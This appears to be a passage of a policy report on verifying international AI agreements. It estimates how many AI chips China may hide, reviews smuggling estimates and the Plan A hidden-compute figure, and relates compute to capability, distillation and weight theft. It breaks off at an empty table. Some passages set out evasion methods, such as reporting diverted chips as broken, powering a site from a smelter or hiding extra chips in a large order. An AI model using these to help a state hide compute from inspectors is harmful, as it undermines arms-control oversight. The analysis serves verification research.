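Cankaya's sealed rooms are meant to make exemptions unnecessary, since only hashes and short verdicts leave the building. But he warns that a room holding both secret data and a rival's programmable equipment must leak almost nothing, because even a few bits could matter. An intelligence agency would probably rather accept a limit on its chips than allow such a room inside its data centre.

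## Finding chips and data centres that were never declared

Meters, taps and sealed rooms only cover data centres that inspectors know about. To judge whether a state has others, a rival can estimate how many AI chips the state should have and subtract those it can locate:

unlocated chips = (chips made at home + chips acquired abroad) − (chips sold, broken or scrapped) − chips located

As in the accounts of known data centres, a small percentage error in the estimated total can be larger than the number of undeclared chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that two independently written articles both put China's stock at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it expresses confidence only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude. Even if the figure were right to within 10 per cent, 280,000 H100-equivalents could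 go unnoticed.

Each term in the formula gives a state some room to cheat. A state with a million chips can move 50,000 working ones elsewhere each year by reporting that 5 per cent have broken, unless inspectors ask to see the broken chips. A state can also train a model on chips it rents in a third country, which never enter its own stock. An agreement would have to specify which state declares rented chips.

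### Counting the chips

Very few factories make advanced AI chips. According to a UN brief (2025), TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. If a state makes no AI chips itself, it has to import them all, and a rival can get a good first estimate of how many it has from the suppliers' sales records. China makes many of its own, mainly at the chipmaker SMIC, so a rival has to estimate that output from outside.

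The estimate starts with wafers, the silicon discs that a factory cuts into individual dies. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. If SMIC used all of this for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. But SMIC also makes phone processors with similar technology, and outsiders cannot easily see how it divides its capacity. They also don't know the yield, which is the share of dies that work. If SMIC gave 10,000 wafers a month to AI chips and each wafer had room for 70 dies, a yield of 30 per cent would give 2.5 million working dies a year, and a yield of 50 per cent would give 4.2 million. If each die is equivalent to 0.4 of an H100, that is a difference of about 670,000 H100-equivalents.

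American analysts with similar information disagree about Chinese chip production. SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei and SMIC are on track to meet large domestic demand. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China is falling further behind, and that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. It notes that Huawei's roadmap showed a 2026 chip less powerful than its existing one, possibly because SMIC was struggling to make good chips in volume. Inspectors with access to SMIC's production records could settle much of this disagreement. Without that access, the United States can only estimate Chinese output within a wide range, and this uncertainty alone could be enough to hide a large covert project.

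Imports leave more records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 chips, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, were missing from the count. The gap could be calculated because Nvidia cooperated and knew both numbers, but it did not show where the missing chips were. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

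Smugglers defeat such records by using somebody else's name. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that sellers work through overseas shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei used a similar method further up the supply chain, obtaining thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other firms, including the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. TSMC presumably knew who had placed each order, but its checks failed to identify who would end up with the wafers.

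Public documents can help find some undeclared chips and data centres. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. That is a tiny fraction of what smugglers are thought to move, so this method mainly catches buyers who have to publish their purchases. Plans can also reveal a site before anyone builds it. Quartz describes Chinese plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts, although a plan does not prove that the chips arrived.

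Suppliers know the most about where chips go, but they also have reasons not to investigate too closely. Quartz notes that a senior US Commerce Department official contradicted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has said that there is no evidence of AI chips being diverted and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. An ordinary lorry can easily carry that weight. American export controls nevertheless leave much of the checking to companies' own compliance programmes, as Fortune (2026) notes in an article about a growing list of smuggling cases. One broker's order for a Chinese appliance maker was so large that it triggered an inspection by Nvidia staff, but the purpose was to check that the equipment was properly installed.

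Governments can also track the chips themselves. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments. The trackers show a shipment's route, but the authorities use them only in cases already under investigation, and a smuggler who finds one can remove it.

Grunewald and Fist propose having chips report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to reply from another machine. It also cannot locate a chip that never replies,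 although if many chips were silent, inspectors would at least know which ones to ask about. China would again have to trust an American design for evidence about American data centres.

### Looking for the buildings

A rival that cannot count the chips directly can look for signs of the electricity they use. An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts, and its share of the power for the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that. A hidden site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The same computing capacity in newer B200 chips might need 80 megawatts. A new site of this size usually needs its own substation and power lines. Satellites can photograph these and the cooling equipment, often for many months during construction.

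A state could get around this by using a site that already has the power. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts. If the owner shut down a tenth of the smelter, the power saved could run about 57,000 H100s. The power lines would look the same. The smelter's sales records might reveal that output had fallen by 50,000 tonnes a year, but satellite images would not.

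Infrared sensors can help find undeclared data centres because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses leaves it as heat. They are most useful for checking whether a building that looks like a warehouse is far hotter than a warehouse should be. A data centre inside a smelter or steelworks would be much harder to pick out because everything around it is hot. Resolution also limits detection. The thermal sensor on Landsat, a public American satellite programme, records one value for each square of ground about 100 metres across, so the heat of a small building blends into its surroundings. Military sensors are presumably better. A state could also make the heat harder to detect by putting the chips underground or releasing the heat into a river.

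Small sites are harder still to find. Fifty buildings with 2,000 H100s each would hold 100,000 chips, but each building would need only 2.8 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Scattered sites used to be poorly suited to training a single large model, but training methods that need less communication between sites are improving. This is one reason to put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is consistent with this. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that some other AI activities would probably be harder to verify.

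Researchers have also tried to list China's data centres one by one. George Washington University summarises a report by the intelligence company Strider and a Washington think tank, which counted more than 250 Chinese AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, on the company's website, puts their capacity at 750 exaFLOPS, or 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, that is 750,000 H100-equivalents. This is about two million fewer than ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, but the gap doesn't show that China is hiding that many chips. A useful comparison needs both numbers for the same day and in the same units, and these two may differ in date and number format. Some of the chips in the larger count may also be abroad or in ordinary company server rooms.

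Inspectors who visit a suspect building can find out whether it holds undeclared chips if they arrive before the chips are moved. But 2,400 H100s fit in 300 servers weighing about 40 tonnes in total, which a few lorries could remove overnight. The oversized power supply and cooling would still be there, and the owner would have to explain them. Inspectors also need good leads. If they can visit only 20 of 200 suspicious buildings a year and cannot tell which are the most suspicious, they have a 10 per cent chance of visiting any given one that year.

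### Smuggling as a test of chip tracking

The American effort to keep advanced chips out of China is the best available test of these methods. Although the United States had the cooperation of the main supplier, the power to prosecute and help from friendly governments, it does not know to within a factor of five how many of the chips reached China.

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Nobody had counted these chips directly, so they modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, smugglers set up shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the second, they set up real cloud companies that buy large numbers directly from server builders or chipmakers, keep some and re-export the rest. The model estimates the number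 of chips moved through each route by multiplying several uncertain quantities. For example, if there were ten cloud companies, each bought 10,000 chips and each re-exported half, the second route would carry 50,000 chips.

Nobody knows the true inputs, so the model uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each input from an estimated range of plausible values, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median is the total that half of the runs exceed. Where possible, the ranges draw on reported cases, such as an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. The result therefore extrapolates from the cases that journalists found, and would be wrong if those cases were unusual.

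Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is close to the model's median, but Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may advertise chips they do not have, or several may advertise the same ones.

Epoch's 2026 study extends the estimate to the end of 2025. It estimates the total from both ends of the smuggling route, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market and reach a buyer in China.

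To estimate diversion, Epoch collected public allegations involving 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Almost nine-tenths of this comes from two cases, Megaspeed's missing chips and an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of equipment. Prosecutors say explicitly that $510 million of the Supermicro equipment reached China, and Epoch assumes that the true amount was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Epoch then has to guess what share of all smuggling has come to light, and uses a median of about 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although a note in the same study gives the top of the range as 60 per cent.

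The model's estimate depends more on this guess about the share of smuggling that gets detected than on any other input. Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The total smuggled would be 1.3 million if they were a tenth of it, 520,000 if they were a quarter, and about 160,000 if they were four-fifths. Epoch based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It reasons that catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments, which is plausible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

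For its resale-side estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. Following the earlier CNAS work, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, with most handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents from the diversion side and about 700,000 from the resale side. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table compares it with estimates by CNAS and by ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria. Figures in the table are in H100-equivalents, and ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

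| Estimate | Smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2025 | Total for both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, so their apparent agreement is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS, and all three depend heavily on the same news stories. Epoch's combined interval is also narrower than either of the two it combines, partly because Epoch averages random draws from both. If the same flaw in the reporting affected both, the averaging would make the result look more certain than it is.

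Even so, the evidence is good enough to show that chip tracking missed a great deal. Epoch's median estimate is about a third of China's total compute and 3 per cent of the world's, which implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents. Even if every chip in the public allegations reached China, about 380,000 of the H100-equivalents in that estimate would have arrived without a public trace. The US government may know about some of these from secret investigations.

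Tracking also took time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for methods that give early and reliable warning. In the Supermicro case, Epoch notes that the public indictment came long after the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the suspected buyer. The relevant date for a rival government is the date of the hold.

There are two reasons to think a search under an agreement would do better. First, the search so far has had little funding. Grunewald and Fist put the annual budget of the responsible Commerce Department bureau at $191 million, less than the value of two large smuggling orders. Second, selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so Beijing could declare them if Washington promised not to punish anyone for the smuggling. Without such an amnesty, the smuggled chips would be the obvious ones to leave off the list.

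### The hidden-compute estimate in Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has estimated how much compute China could hide from a much more thorough search. The estimate is part of Plan A, the proposal in the group's *AI 2040* (July 2026), in which the United States and China agree to control AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. The numbers are model outputs from a group that wants such a deal and describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

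*Introducing Plan A*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises how the search would work. The two governments would first take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They would find most existing chips in giant data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. All the chips would then go to licensed data centres that both sides can audit.

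A reader's comment under a follow-up post, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, quotes the main estimate, which is that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation" if it began a competent diversion effort a year before the deal. This is an 80 per cent interval, so under the model there is a one in five chance that the true figure is outside it.

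The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is at least consistent with the interval, since the world in the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.5 million would be 0.75 per cent of that. But someone who appears to be one of the project's members replied that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection". It may therefore be the amount China would divert, in which case the amount that stays hidden would be somewhat lower. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent.

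Alexander's own post gives a different number. He writes that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent. He contributed some text to Plan A but is not listed as an author, and he says that the post is only his opinion. His 1.5 per cent looks like the upper end of the interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, rounded up, but he also applies it to China's chips alone, whereas the interval refers to the world's compute. By Epoch's figures, China had about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share still held in 2029, 1.5 per cent of China's chips would be 270,000 H100-equivalents, and 1.5 per cent of the world's would be 3 million. The interval would equal between 1 and 16 per cent of China's own stock, so at the upper end American auditors would have found only 84 per cent of China's chips.

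The follow-up post says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and that substantial uncertainty remains. It also asks other researchers to improve the analysis.

### Weaker agreements and hidden American chips

The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. Alexander explains that the scenario deliberately has the United States make only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and cheat when it benefits them. A real administration might staff the search badly or trade away parts of it. The estimate also assumes that the diversion starts only a year before the deal. A state that expected an agreement could start earlier, and the smuggling networks already exist.

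The scenario's late date probably helps the searchers. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch's median estimate were 3 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025. If all of them were still hidden in 2029, they would be only 0.3 per cent of a stock of 200 million. Under a deal in the next year or two, they would be a larger share than that, because much less new capacity would have been added.

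A capability declaration would also come with far less access than Plan A, since two states could exchange declarations without joint control of chip factories, shared customer records or auditors in every large data centre. The 0.1 to 1.4 per cent range does not apply to such an agreement, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for one. The smuggling record is a better guide, and suggests that the United States could miss several hundred thousand H100-equivalents in China. An agreement that opened only the factories' production and sales records would fall somewhere between Plan A and a bare exchange of declarations, and would probably reduce the uncertainty more than any number of extra satellites.

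China faces the same problem with the United States, but the chips would be hidden in a different way. American agencies can buy chips legally, so they don't need smugglers. A cloud company could add 75,000 chips to an order for a million others and install the extra chips in a classified building, and Nvidia's records would show an ordinary sale to a regular customer. If the 75,000 chips were equivalent to H100s, they would be about 0.3 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, which is already within the range Plan A gives for a Chinese covert project. In a discussion of the scenario between the AI Futures Project and its readers, one commenter expects that both governments could run covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders.

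China would start with some advantages. American technology companies publish their spending, local newspapers report on new data centres, and Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter. But Beijing cannot audit TSMC or demand Nvidia's customer list. The American stock is also much larger, so the same percentage error covers many more chips. If the United States had 15 million H100-equivalents, a 2 per cent error would be 300,000. To reduce that error, Chinese inspectors would need the serial numbers of the chips that TSMC made for American companies. They would then need to check a random sample of those numbers against the chips in the racks, including racks in classified buildings.

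## How capable a model could be built with the compute that is missed

If China hid 1.5 million H100-equivalents, they could do about 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, assuming each runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second with 40 per cent utilisation. That is nearly 40 times Epoch's 2025 estimate of Grok 4's training compute. The 1.5 million figure is the median that a reader attributed to the Plan A model.

A single training run would use less than that, because developers also need chips for experiments and rarely train one model for a whole year. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes a run of 100 days. In 100 days the hidden chips would do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or ten times the Grok 4 figure. The paper also doubles the speed of each chip, because chips work about twice as fast in number formats with fewer digits. With the same doubling, the hidden chips would do 20 times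 the Grok 4 figure.

But Grok 4 came out in 2025, and the best declared models have improved since. A rival should therefore compare hidden training compute with the compute used to train the best declared model. In the Plan A scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a time when the world has some 200 million, about half of them used for AI research. If the largest legal developer had 20 million, the covert project would have one-fortieth as many.

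### From operations to test scores

Two developers can use the same number of operations and produce models with very different capabilities, so a limit on hidden compute does not by itself limit hidden capability. Scher and Thiergart call their threshold on compute for pre-training, the first long stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, a proxy. They chose it because an ideal rule, perhaps one based on approving a safety case for each system, is hard to discuss while the science of AI safety is so undeveloped. A capability declaration needs a closer link between compute and scores, because its margin δ is measured in score points.

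Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide one. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, and related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b rises as methods and data improve. Their central estimate of k is 0.168 with natural logarithms, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Epoch's index uses the same approach on a different scale. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in their data, and Epoch puts recent growth at 14 points a year, so one unit is worth roughly 25 points and a tenfold increase in compute about 10. The two rates cover different periods, and this conversion could easily be off by a fifth. With it, a rival can estimate how far a hidden model would be above or below the best listed one:

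gap in points ≈ 10 × log₁₀(e × hidden training compute ÷ training compute of the best listed model)

The factor e is how many times more efficiently the hidden project uses its compute than the listed one does. If both projects have the same methods and data, e is 1, and the hidden project would need about twice the listed model's compute to beat it by three points. With a fortieth of the compute, its model would be about 16 points behind, which is a little over a year of progress at the current pace. Ho and colleagues also found that a model's score on their scale predicts fairly well the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a person would need. By their formula, a model 16 points behind could complete tasks about a tenth as long.

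The estimate of k is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, which are far less capable than the models of 2026, and the individual values imply gains of 7 to 12 points for a tenfold increase. The formula can distinguish a gap of 16 points from a gap of 3, but it can't distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 5.

The same number of hidden chips also matters more in a country whose leading company has fewer chips. For example, the best listed Chinese model might come from a company with 200,000 H100-equivalents and the best American one from a company with 3 million. A hidden Chinese project with 1.5 million would have 7.5 times as many as the Chinese company, and its model would be about nine points ahead. An American project of the same size would have half as many as the American company, and its model would be about three points behind.

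A state can also gain by pooling chips that several companies own. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that a national project combining American compute would have four to five times as much as the largest existing project. By the formula, that increase is worth six or seven points. If the chips were in known data centres, the accounts should show the merger. However, more chips do not guarantee a good model. Berg and Ho note that developers need trial runs before a large increase in scale, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and work than expected. A covert team might do worse because it cannot recruit openly.

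### How a shortage of compute slows research

Hidden chips could also do AI research. Once AI systems do most of this work, the rate of progress depends partly on how many copies can run and how many experiments they can do. AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the research compute, an AI-driven acceleration of research would take six times as long, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* attributes a slightly lower figure to the project, about five, and applies it to each tenfold difference in compute, so that a hundredfold difference changes the speed by a factor of 25.

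In a discussion in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone writing for the project says that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading developers had before the deal. If the sixfold estimate compounds in the same way, the covert project would need about 14 years to make the progress a leading developer could make in one, or between 6 and 22 years at the ends of the interval. The same person estimates a roughly 10 per cent chance that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50 per cent chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly weaken by then.

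The sixfold estimate comes from a model of how research works, because nobody has observed the same acceleration at two levels of compute. AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. It also wants research on how much progress would slow if developers could not run large experiments. If most good ideas come from small experiments, a covert project with few chips would lose less progress than the estimate suggests.

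A covert project may not need to make its own discoveries, either. Forethought expects software progress, unlike hardware progress, to leak to covert projects. Plan A reduces this problem by having legal developers improve their models mainly with more chips and hold back on new methods. An exchange of capability declarations alone would not require this restraint, so American and Chinese companies would keep inventing methods, some of which would spread through papers, job changes and spying. The 14 years would then be a large overestimate.

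If a state used secret research to improve its listed models too, their scores might rise unusually fast. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their scale could detect such an acceleration. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average, so a rival could treat a detection as a reason to ask questions but not as proof.

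### How quickly training is getting cheaper

Each year, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, including one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that the compute needed falls by a factor of three to four per year. More recent work points to faster progress. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of about six, but their range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten when later stages of training are included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how little compute newer models needed to reach a level that others had already reached. It finds a factor of 16 to 60 per year, depending on how the results are combined, but predicts about 20 for the following year.

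The last column of the table is for a project with a thirtieth of the compute used to train today's best model. It shows how long, at each rate, the project would wait before that compute was enough to match the model.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | What it covers | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate cited by MIRI | 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (range 1–50×) | Models at the frontier | 1.9 years |
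| Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | All stages of training | 1.5 years |
| MIRI | 20× (80% interval 2–200×) | Catching up, all stages of training | 1.1 years |

The estimates vary so much because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and because few tests stay useful long enough to compare old and new models. Developers may also tune their models for well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI notes that the uncertainty ranges in published estimates for pre-training run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and says its own best guess might change from day to day.

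More efficient training methods don't by themselves help a hidden model overtake the best listed one. If the declared developers use the same new methods, both models improve and the gap stays about the same. The hidden project gains only if its methods are better. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a six-month lead in methods makes e about 2.4, which adds four points. That would exceed a three-point margin even if the hidden model used no more compute than the listed one. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same lead adds five points.

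The table matters more to a rival that fears a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, than to one that wants to know who is ahead. That ability does not become less dangerous when the declared models improve. A limit on hidden compute that prevents a state from secretly building a model with that ability today may not prevent it in two years.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why small projects might gain less from new methods. An earlier study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency was lost. They also compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. At small scales, they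 could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more as training runs get larger.

Forethought suggests that legal developers could favour methods like these, because a covert project with few chips would gain little from them. This is promising, but "small" in the experiments meant at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP. A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could do more than a billion times as much in 100 days. No one has published the relevant comparison, of methods at 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI points out that even the results for 10²³ FLOP are extrapolations.

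Adding up the chips' computation would not reveal a better training method, because a more efficient project uses less computation. Inspectors might see the method in the training code when they re-ran a sample at a known data centre, but they could not do this at a hidden one.

### Further training of a model that already exists

A state can improve a finished model with much less compute than it took to build. According to Ho and colleagues, all the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.51 units higher than GPT-4o on their scale, or about 13 points by the conversion above. Outsiders generally think OpenAI built o1 by further training a model like GPT-4o, although some of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each question.

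The Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for a similar case in 2025. It trained its V3 base model further on 512 chips for about 200 hours, and the share of problems the model solved in an American mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. The extra training used less than 4 per cent of the compute DeepSeek had spent on V3, and by the formula it should have added less than a fifth of a point. The formula applies when developers do more of the same kind of training, and it can be badly wrong when they find a new kind.

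A state with a million chips has almost nine billion chip-hours a year. DeepSeek's extra training would use about a thousandth of one per cent of them, which is too little to detect from any total. Inspectors could still find the run at a known data centre if they sampled the centre's record, or if the developer later used the improved model heavily.

The gain would probably be smaller today, because a state's best listed model will already have had a great deal of this training. It is unclear how much a few more weeks of it would add. OpenAI claims that an internal model solved over 100 long-standing problems within a month of training, which suggests that the gain can still be large, but the company has not said how much compute that month took.

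### Learning from a rival's model

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute. DistilBERT is a small model from 2019, and the savings may not be as large for frontier models. If they were, a state could distil a model like Grok 4 with about 4,300 H100s in 100 days. The chips would need around six megawatts, so a search for unusual buildings would probably miss them.

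Some developers already seem to distill their rivals' models. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company had all accused China of training copies on their models' outputs. It is unclear whether American law forbids this. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, drew on thousands of Chinese procurement documents and found that the People's Liberation Army was buying models distilled from American ones or trained on American compute.

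Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind the American leaders, which is seven points at the current pace. If a Chinese laboratory secretly distilled the best American model and ended up two points below it, the copy would be five points above the best model on China's list. China's declaration would be incomplete even with a three-point margin. The American company would have a better chance of discovering the project than inspectors counting chips in China, because it might notice suspicious traffic from the accounts that collected its model's answers.

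Washington could at least set a rough upper limit on how capable such a model would be, because distillation alone seldom produces a copy better than the original. It could plan as if China has a model about as good as the best American one that Chinese users can access. This limit is less reliable if the laboratory then trains the copy further with its own methods. AI Futures Project lists better ways to limit the gain from distillation among its unsolved problems.

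### Stolen weights

Copying a model file would be trivial for a thief with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, the copy would take three months, long enough for security staff to notice. A spy could get around this limit by carrying the file out on a drive.

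A thief could also get unreleased models. If American companies' internal models are about five points ahead of their public ones and the public ones are seven points ahead of China's, a theft could give China a model 12 points better than anything on its list. Both figures are rough, and there is no public record of a state doing this. The United States would gain much less by stealing Chinese models, because the best of them are weaker and some Chinese developers publish their weights anyway.

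Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing AI have been mixed. Beijing blocks American AI services and prefers its companies to use domestic chips, which suggests it does not want to depend on American technology. But he points out that China could not test Anthropic's Mythos, and would have to steal it to find out what it could do. A reliable American declaration of capabilities would weaken that motive, since Beijing could learn the scores without stealing the model.

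Training accounts would not reveal that China had stolen a model, because China would not have trained it. Inference records would help only if China ran the stolen model on a large scale at a known data centre. AI Futures Project says it is uncertain whether developers could tell early on if they could prevent theft. The Plan A scenario assumes that developers become confident enough to resume scaling in January 2030.

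### More computing when a model runs

A state could also use hidden chips to run a model it has already declared. DeepSeek found that its trained model got a little over 70 per cent of competition problems right with one attempt at each, and about 87 per cent when it attempted each problem 64 times and gave the most common answer. This took 64 times as much computation per problem but did not change the model's weights.

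A state with hidden chips can do more with its declared model, though the declaration remains true if the tests limit computing per question. With 500,000 hidden chips in addition to a million declared ones, the state could run 50 per cent more copies of the model or let them work longer. The accounts would include this work at known data centres, although inspectors might have trouble distinguishing long attempts at one hard problem from thousands of ordinary requests. At a hidden site, inspectors would know neither the amount of work nor its purpose. A rival that wants to know how much work a state's AI can do, as well as how good its best model is, therefore needs an estimate of the hidden chips even if the list of models is complete.

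### How far compute can still serve as a limit

There is a good case for relying on compute where a state has to build its best model itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project thinks a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with transparent projects, according to a summary of an interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The formula supports his view if the difference in compute is large. With a thirtieth of the compute, a project would need to be about 60 times more efficient to beat the best listed model by three points. By most of the estimates above, that would take a lead in methods of more than a year. Such a lead is possible, but there seems to be no documented case of a project leading the field with so little compute.

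One reason to be less confident is that, according to Epoch AI, models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because developers had better data. If declared runs stop growing while the hidden stock of chips keeps increasing, the gap between them narrows even without a secret discovery. A state would need to compare the two at every declaration, because last year's limit on hidden compute could be much too high.

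An agreement could make the limit last longer by also restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* lists 28 mechanisms for checking such restrictions, including some for finding covert projects. Such an agreement would be far more intrusive than an exchange of test scores, and companies would have to reveal much of what gives them an advantage over competitors.

At present, the compute limit is more useful to Beijing than to Washington. The United States might plausibly have 300,000 hidden H100-equivalents against a leading company with 3 million, and a model trained on those hidden chips would be about ten points behind. The United States could steal or distil little from abroad to make up the difference. Washington is proportionally much less certain about China's compute. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips equals about a third of China's compute,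 probably more than any single Chinese developer has, and a Chinese project could also learn from American models. Until Washington can account for more of those chips, the capability of its own best model is probably a safer upper limit on what China might be hiding than any limit calculated from Chinese compute.

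## What insiders can report, and to whom

A stolen model, or a listed model that its developer has trained for a few more weeks, uses too little compute to stand out in the accounts, but the people who work with it know about it. An engineer who uses a model every day and cannot find it on her country's declaration knows that the list is incomplete, without needing an estimate of chips or training efficiency.

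Large AI projects have many insiders. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini. These lists probably leave out most data-centre staff and suppliers. But a secret project could be much smaller. A run on 512 chips, like DeepSeek's extra training, might need only a few dozen people, so the models hardest to detect through compute may also have the fewest insiders. Once the state started using the model, the analysts, programmers or soldiers working with it would add to that number.

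AI systems that write software and run experiments could also shrink these teams. Baker and colleagues think some people would probably remain, such as managers and data centre maintenance staff. They also suggest that states could require developers to train these AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this behaviour from a model, but it would need a person to do so, and that person could report it.

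### What each insider could confirm

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about different kinds of violation. The table below adapts their list to capability declarations and adds evaluators and military users.

| Insider | What they could confirm | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
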